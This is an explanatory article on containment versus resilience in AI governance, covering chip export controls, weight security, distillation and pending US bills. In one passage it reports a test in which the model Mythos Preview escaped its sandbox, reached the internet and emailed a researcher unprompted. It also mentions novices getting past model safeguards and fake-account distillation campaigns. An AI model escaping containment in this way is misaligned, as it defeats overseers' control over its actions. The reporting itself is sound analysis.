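# Containment versus resilience in governing the spread of advanced AI capabilities

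## What do containment and resilience mean?

Containment and resilience are two ways of governing an AI capability that could do serious harm. Containment restricts the capability to a few approved actors. Resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand that harm, whoever has the capability. The AI company Anthropic had to choose between them in April 2026, when its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a Note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), records that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced models with broadly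 similar abilities shortly afterwards.

A company in that position can limit the model to a few trusted users, or focus on getting the flaws fixed before rivals catch up. Anthropic did some of each. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain critical software so that they could search their own code for flaws. AI policy researchers disagree about whether that is the right mix and how long the restriction can remain worthwhile.

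### Software flaws and AI models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using a vulnerability in an attack. Some exploits combine several vulnerabilities. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview found a chain of vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

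The ability to find vulnerabilities helps both attackers, who exploit them, and defenders, who patch them. The offence–defence balance describes which side a capability helps more in a given field.

The AI models at issue consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which represent the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them. Both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips, but training needs far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Someone who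 already has the weights can skip all of this, which is why much of containment consists of guarding them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The companies that build frontier models usually keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send in requests. They can then watch how people use the model, block some requests and cut off a customer who abuses it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. The developer cannot recall the model, and a user with modest skill can often train away its safeguards.

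Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from its first developer to many other actors. Other developers may reproduce the capability through their own research, or a thief may steal the model's weights. A developer may also use distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without its developer needing access to the teacher's weights. The lag is the time between a capability's appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

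### Containment

Many writers call containment nonproliferation, after the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states have worked together to keep fissile material away from terrorists even when they agreed on little else, and that they could do the same with dangerous AI. Its version of nonproliferation has three parts. Compute security keeps advanced chips with legitimate users, information security protects weights and sensitive research, and AI security puts safeguards on the models that people can use.

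A company can choose to contain a capability, as Anthropic did, or a government can order it to. According to an analysis in the national security publication Lawfare (2026), the Trump administration temporarily banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June 2026. A milder form of containment is trusted access, in which a developer gives a restricted model to vetted users, usually defenders, before releasing it to the public or instead of doing so.

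A developer can contain a dangerous capability without withholding the whole model. It can sell the model to everyone but use filters to block requests for help with an attack, and exempt people who have shown that they do security work. Anthropic expanded a programme of this kind in October 2026. Security professionals who qualify can apply for one of three tiers of access, and the filters block fewer of their requests.

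The word "containment" has two other common uses, which cause a good deal of confusion. Some researchers speak of containing an AI system itself by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the system can reach. They are worried about what the system might do on its own, whoever is using it. In cybersecurity, containment means stopping an attacker who has broken into one part of a network from reaching the rest. Adrian and colleagues use the word in all three ways in a single paper. Under the label "Containment Failure", they describe a controlled test in which Mythos Preview got out of its sandbox, reached the public internet and sent a researcher an unsolicited email. They also want banks to contain breaches with technical controls that limit how far an intruder can move. When they caution policymakers against depending on containment, they mean restricted access.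 Only this last kind of containment is an alternative to resilience, since a bank that seals off an infected system is practising resilience.

### Resilience

Resilience is a broader concept than containment, and its definition is less settled. Bengio and colleagues describe a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same four verbs. In Bengio and colleagues' cyberattack examples, an organisation resists an attack by asking for a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs one by dividing its network into segments, so that it can isolate infected machines while backup systems keep critical functions running. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. If it then reports the incident to a body that can learn from it, other organisations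 can adapt. None of these measures depends on knowing which AI model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to separate containment from resilience. It traces harm through five stages: a developer creates a capability, the capability diffuses, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Measures that act on development or diffusion are "capability-modifying". Measures that act on use, initial harm or impact are adaptation, which the paper defines as reducing the expected damage from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. In this framework, resilience is society's capacity to keep adapting.

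In this scheme, containment measures limit the diffusion of AI capabilities. A law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check each order for dangerous genetic sequences also restricts access, but to DNA rather than AI. It counts as resilience because it works however much AI help the buyer has. Trusted access combines the two. Keeping the model from the public is containment, while the patches that trusted users write with its help add resilience by making everyone's software harder to attack.

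Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares the two approaches with climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defences to cope with the warming that happens anyway. It also draws a comparison with road safety. Road deaths began to fall from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This precedent suggests that adaptation can work but can take a long time, and Bernardi grants that AI is a harder case because it is spreading so fast and into so many uses.

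The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) define resilience more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use an older definition, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", but their examples go well beyond patches and backups. They include a free press, whistleblower protections, early warning systems and, with some caution, the promotion of competition among AI developers through open releases of models. This last item affects whether resilience is compatible with containment. A government can strengthen defences and restrict a dangerous model at the same time, but if resilience also means making powerful models widely available, every restriction reduces it to some extent.

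### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

How long containment can work depends on what it is meant to contain. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whatever the most advanced models are at the time. Someone tracking how fast the field is approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, has a frontier target and can follow the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as Toner's example of being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Once any model can do that, the danger exists, however far the frontier has since moved.

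Training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, while reproducing any given level of performance gets cheaper. Frontier targets therefore involve a few very large projects, while fixed-capability targets involve a growing number of small ones. Toner asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

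The same policy can therefore be sensible for one target and hopeless for the other. Export controls on chips will not stop a person from putting eight of them in a basement, as Toner points out, but they can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand. Bernardi and colleagues had similarly argued a year earlier that controls on an absolute level of capability would apply to more and more small actors, perhaps eventually individual citizens, while controls on relative performance might stay feasible.

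One reply is that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can hold off attackers with an older one. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases and treats it as one part of a defence. But it depends on defenders using the newer model, and a water utility with two IT staff may not.

For fixed-capability targets, Toner proposes the idea of an adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. The buffer can start earlier than the lag, which begins when a frontier model has the capability. Either delaying the spread or forecasting better would therefore lengthen the buffer. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful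 help.

### How the debate developed

In 2024, when most work on the risks of advanced AI dealt with the models themselves, Bernardi and colleagues called for adaptation to complement that work. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the main case for nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner replied that an indefinite nonproliferation regime would fail and would damage freedom in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor, also in 2025, argued that nobody could enforce nonproliferation and that relying on it would leave society with single points of failure. In the IMF Note of June 2026, written after Mythos, Adrian and colleagues applied the question to banks and their supervisors and concluded that policymakers "cannot rely on a narrow containment strategy alone".

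The two camps are closer than these descriptions suggest. Toner favours "limited, targeted" efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, as wanting nonproliferation to last indefinitely. Even Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who are among the strongest critics of restriction, allow in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Most participants want some containment and some resilience, but differ over which should take priority and for how long.

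Part of that difference comes from what they expect AI to become. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain able to control AI, but they grant that anyone who foresees a superintelligence would find nonproliferation appealing and perhaps necessary. Toner argues for adaptation only against misuse by people, and is much less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control.

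## Why keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands?

Advocates of containment argue that AI lowers the skill needed to cause mass harm, that some people will try to cause it, and that a single success could be catastrophic. Because defences are not ready, they say, governments and companies should restrict access to the capabilities that make such harm easier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* as part of a larger plan. They expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They consider terrorists less predictable than states, so they aim to limit what terrorists can do.

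### Skill and motive

In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that with AI to guide it through each step, a similar group could make and spread a disease. They also argue that AI could let much smaller groups mount cyberattacks like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Only states and highly skilled operatives can mount such attacks now.

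In biology, the evidence that AI helps novices is strong for computer work and weaker for laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, and nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the safeguards to obtain sensitive information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory and found that the models did not significantly change how many completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work takes practical skill that computer tasks don't measure. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

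Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about the trend. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reports company measurements from mid-2025 suggesting that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks that models without safeguards are nearing the point where someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, could produce a bioweapon from start to finish. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that several other developers have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help.

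Hacking already requires less skill than it used to. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an amateur who broke into 14 companies while AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did the routine work. However, the amateur left serious gaps in the operation, and the break-ins fell far short of mass harm.

Skill matters so much because the people able to cause a catastrophe have seldom wanted to. Amodei points out that someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. AI could give comparable skill to a larger group of people who have the motive but lack the discipline to study for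 years.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that such people may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and might take months of patient work. It also lacks the military trappings that appeal to many violent people. Amodei replies that organised terrorists do have patience, as the September 11 hijackers showed, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would bet against an immediate attack once many people could carry one out, but he worries about the cumulative risk across millions of people and several years.

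### Harm and readiness

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would restrict only some of the technologies that a criminal might find useful, depending on the offence–defence balance in each field. They want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely. They would restrict those that favour attackers if the harm could grow into a catastrophe, but they call the matter debatable if the harm would stay local.

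Biology fits their rule best. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a pandemic before anyone has a vaccine, and many viruses still have no cure. Defenders have to detect the outbreak, then vaccinate and treat whole populations. Amodei concludes that preventing misuse will have to be the main protection until better technology shifts the balance towards defenders.

Computer systems vary more in how well they can be defended. Operators of power and water systems often leave known flaws unpatched for years, sometimes decades, because they cannot interrupt service, depend on old software, or bought from a developer that has since closed. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts these systems with the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates and is much harder to attack for long. An attack on a power grid could destroy transformers that take years to replace. Amodei is more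 hopeful about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are less likely to kill people and defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

That makes the argument for containment much stronger for pathogens than for software, and stronger for a power grid than for a browser. The argument also depends on time, since better defences could make a restriction unnecessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that this will happen in the worst cases. They cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American Cold War attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which never came close to stopping a full attack.

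### How risk grows with the number of actors

A simple calculation shows why the number of people with access matters. Let *p* be the chance that one actor causes a catastrophe in a given year, and *n* the number of actors with the capability. The chance that a given actor does not cause one is 1 − *p*. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

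1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that *p* is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. This is an assumed figure, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Actors with the capability | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation might last once many people could destroy it. The risk reaches 50% after roughly 0.7/(*np*) years. In the example, that is about 700 years with 10 actors and about eight months with 10,000.

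Defences such as vaccines, patched software and backups lower *p* by reducing the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe. While the total risk is small, it is close to *n* × *p*, so cutting *p* to a tenth reduces it about as much as cutting the number of actors to a tenth. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to prefer either containment or resilience. But if access spreads from 10 actors to 10,000, defences alone would have to make each actor a thousand times less dangerous to bring the yearly risk back to 0.1%.

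The result also depends on the actors being independent and alike. Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 will never attack and the last one certainly will. The average chance is still 0.01%, but a catastrophe is certain. Or suppose everyone depends on the same method of attack, which has a 10% chance of working. If it works, each actor has a 0.1% chance of using it successfully that year. The average is again 0.01%, but the yearly risk is only about 10%, because nine times out of ten nobody can succeed.

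Real data for this calculation are hard to find. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used them as a stand-in for those able to misuse such a technique. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. At that rate, civilisation would have about a one in six chance of surviving ten years. More than ten years have passed since 2015 without such a plague, which suggests that far fewer people are able to make one, or that they are less inclined to. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk, though still a good guide to its direction.

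*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, calls for security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It does not try to stop a superpower from stealing weights, because security that tight could take years to build and would drive out the Chinese researchers who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. These priorities fit the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, since theft by a state gives the model to one more actor, while publication gives it to anyone with suitable hardware.

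### Losing the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether a government that sees no need for restrictions today could still impose them if it wanted them later. Barnett builds on a draft international agreement from colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the agreement, states would ban any training that uses more than a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes dangerous models cheaper to train. People could still run existing models.

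The plan focuses on training because training is much easier to detect than use. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, whereas the finished model can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters to control who runs it. Governments could not rely on deleting the model either, because none could prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy. Developers make many copies during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

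Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Developers evade the monitoring of their chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running time | Training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research | None |
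| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

All five pathways that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or finished models. Governments cannot make researchers forget an efficient training method, though they can try to round up scattered chips, and a country that refuses inspectors may later let them in.

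Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and takes this as a reason to act early. But the same reasoning would support restrictions at any date, since nobody could show that it was too soon. His proposals are milder than the argument might suggest. Governments would track chips, develop ways to monitor them, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and open talks between the United States and China. None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model, and Barnett expects the costs to be relatively small.

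Some capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, already exist in several companies' models. It is too late to prevent the training of those models, so containment means controlling who runs them, which is harder.

### The nuclear comparison

Advocates of containment often point out that the world has kept nuclear weapons to a few states and, so far, away from terrorists. It has done so largely by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. A nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and making either takes an industrial plant. Weapon designs are comparatively well known, as Sotos notes, but they are useless without the material.

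Inspectors can count nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of how much a country has and checks them with seals, cameras and inspections. States accept this as part of a bargain under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

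*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI chips, like fissile material, have civilian and military uses, are expensive, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. More compute has also reliably produced more capable models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Unlike uranium, chips can even be designed to report their location. Baker, one of the researchers surveyed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement might be no harder than it was for nuclear weapons, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware.

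Border guards can use radiation detectors to find nuclear material, but not chips. The same chips and models can also serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those steps. No comparable step separates a model that helps chemists find new drugs from one that could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

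The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for model weights. Unlike a state that gives away a bomb, a developer that shares its weights still has them, and so does everyone who makes a copy. Knowledge is also most of what an attacker needs in AI, whereas a would-be bomb-maker could not use it without uranium.

Algorithms lie somewhere in between. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips provide, and nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes enough compute to attract attention. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands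 of people have skills relevant to frontier development, so a government would know whom to watch, unless AI takes over the research.

Critics think these differences make the nuclear regime the wrong model for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls that regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. It argues that chips do not meet this condition because smugglers already move them, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. It adds that owning even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

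The nuclear regime is under strain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). This is a problem for Barnett, who cites the START treaties as evidence that distrustful rivals can accept intrusive inspections. It matters less to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who rely on rivals' shared interest in keeping nuclear material from terrorists. They cite the American programme that helped Russia secure its stocks after the Soviet Union collapsed.

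The best reply to the critics is that containment does not need a perfect equivalent of uranium. AI's value to an army or an economy may well rise gradually, but misuse depends on fixed capabilities, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. As long as training such a model takes large clusters, keeping those clusters away from terrorists and small hostile states would stop them from training one, but not from running one that somebody else had published. AI Frontiers grants that export controls give the countries imposing them "a window of time before competitors catch up", and says the policy question is then what to do with that time.

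## Which controls restrict access, and how does each weaken?

Governments and companies can restrict access to a capability at several points, from the sale of chips used to train a model to the handling of a customer's request. The table lists the main controls and who enforces each in the United States.

| Control | What it restricts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Compute for training and running models | Commerce Department |
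| Weight security | Theft of a finished model | The developer |
| Vetting, filters and monitoring | Use of a model that the developer hosts | The developer |
| Measures against distillation | Training of rival models on a model's answers | The developer |
| Limits on release | Sale or publication of a dangerous model | The developer, and occasionally the government |

### Chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence and whether to grant one.

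The size of Chinese data centres suggests that the controls have had a large effect. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. It uses satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the chips inside can draw. It then uses estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips the buildings probably hold. It estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

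China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips. Huawei is especially short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. The research group Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory it will get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

Smuggling finished chips is easier than making them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but other evidence also suggests it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify likely routes, including purchases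 by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, over five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger.

Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, because the rules on physical exports did not cover remote access. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the controls have large gaps, but closing them would cut China's AI compute nearly in half, at least until Chinese factories made up the difference.

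The Commerce Department moved against both routes in November 2026. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Exporters also need additional licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. The data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the rule relies partly on companies that would lose business if they found a problem.

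A government can also loosen its own controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A policy change on that scale could weaken the controls more than smuggling does.

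China could train strong models even under strict chip controls. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and Horinger's chip count alone falls within that range. The controls mainly limit how many large training runs Chinese developers can carry out and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

### Model weights

American developers largely decide for themselves how well to protect their weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the government later rolled the framework back. An export control makes it illegal to send weights abroad without a licence, but does little to prevent theft.

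In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for stronger controls. They developed four options for AI developers by studying seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and by interviewing experts on AI and security.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
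|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Standards as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the legal standards would be likely to protect weights from a foreign state. Government inspectors would audit developers and try to break into their systems, and they could suspend a company's operations if it failed to comply. Developers would have to submit security plans and report incidents. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to cost the industry most and would reserve it for a government that thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that worries mainly about ordinary crime could reasonably choose a cheaper option.

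Outsiders have little evidence about how well weight security works now. A developer may not know that its weights have been stolen, and the thief has no reason to announce it. Each additional employee or data centre that handles the weights adds an opportunity for theft. A single theft is enough to defeat this control, because the developer cannot recall the copy.

### Users of hosted models

Vetting, filters and monitoring have an advantage over the other controls because a developer that hosts its own model can tighten them after release if it discovers a new danger.

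Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that the leading American companies use several layers of monitoring and prevention, with "mixed success". These layers are improving, but each extra check makes the product harder for honest customers to use.

Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that governments should focus more on this kind of control and less on chips. It expects the work to look more like fraud prevention than nonproliferation. The comparison is good, but it also shows the weakness of such controls, since banks catch a lot of fraud without eliminating it.

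Anthropic's dispute with the Chinese technology company Alibaba shows how hard detection can be. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to the Senate banking committee, accused people linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only by connecting many accounts that looked ordinary on their own, and by the time it did, the operators had collected millions of answers.

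### Distillation

Anthropic believes Alibaba wanted those answers for distillation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using a model's outputs to train competitors. Developers can also close suspicious accounts and hide the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before answering, which is valuable training material. American export controls do not cover large-scale distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

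Training on the answers of US models is now routine in Chinese industry. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, found that the practice had spread well beyond academic experiments. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. If the provider later closes the account, the team still has the answers.

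In a September 2026 advisory reported by The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment.

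The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common and legal. Developers often distill their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The American complaint is about fake accounts, broken terms of service and the scale of the copying.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, although the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by Just Security. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

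In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's Klein called the gains from earlier campaigns by Chinese developers "meaningful" and "substantial". The company could not say precisely how large they were, because its records show how many questions fake accounts ask but not what a rival's model would have been like without the answers.

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. These limits offer some reassurance to a government that wants to stay ahead, but less to one that wants to keep a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, from spreading at all.

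### Release and the power to block it

A developer that publishes its weights gives up every control it had over users. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that licences are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes. They propose that developers release models in tiers and make weights public only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable. But they also found no common standard for judging this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tiers would work only if every developer capable of building such models adopted them, including the least cautious.

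The US government used its export-control powers to temporarily block Anthropic's latest models in June 2026. A bipartisan group of House members called this "a significant new application" of those powers and asked whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*).

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would put such a power on a clearer footing. None had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The differences are considerable:

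- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

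Anthropic had circulated a narrower bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, that bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Schiff's bill would instead make the developer wait for permission. Requiring permission before release matters a great deal for open-weight models, because a court cannot undo a release.

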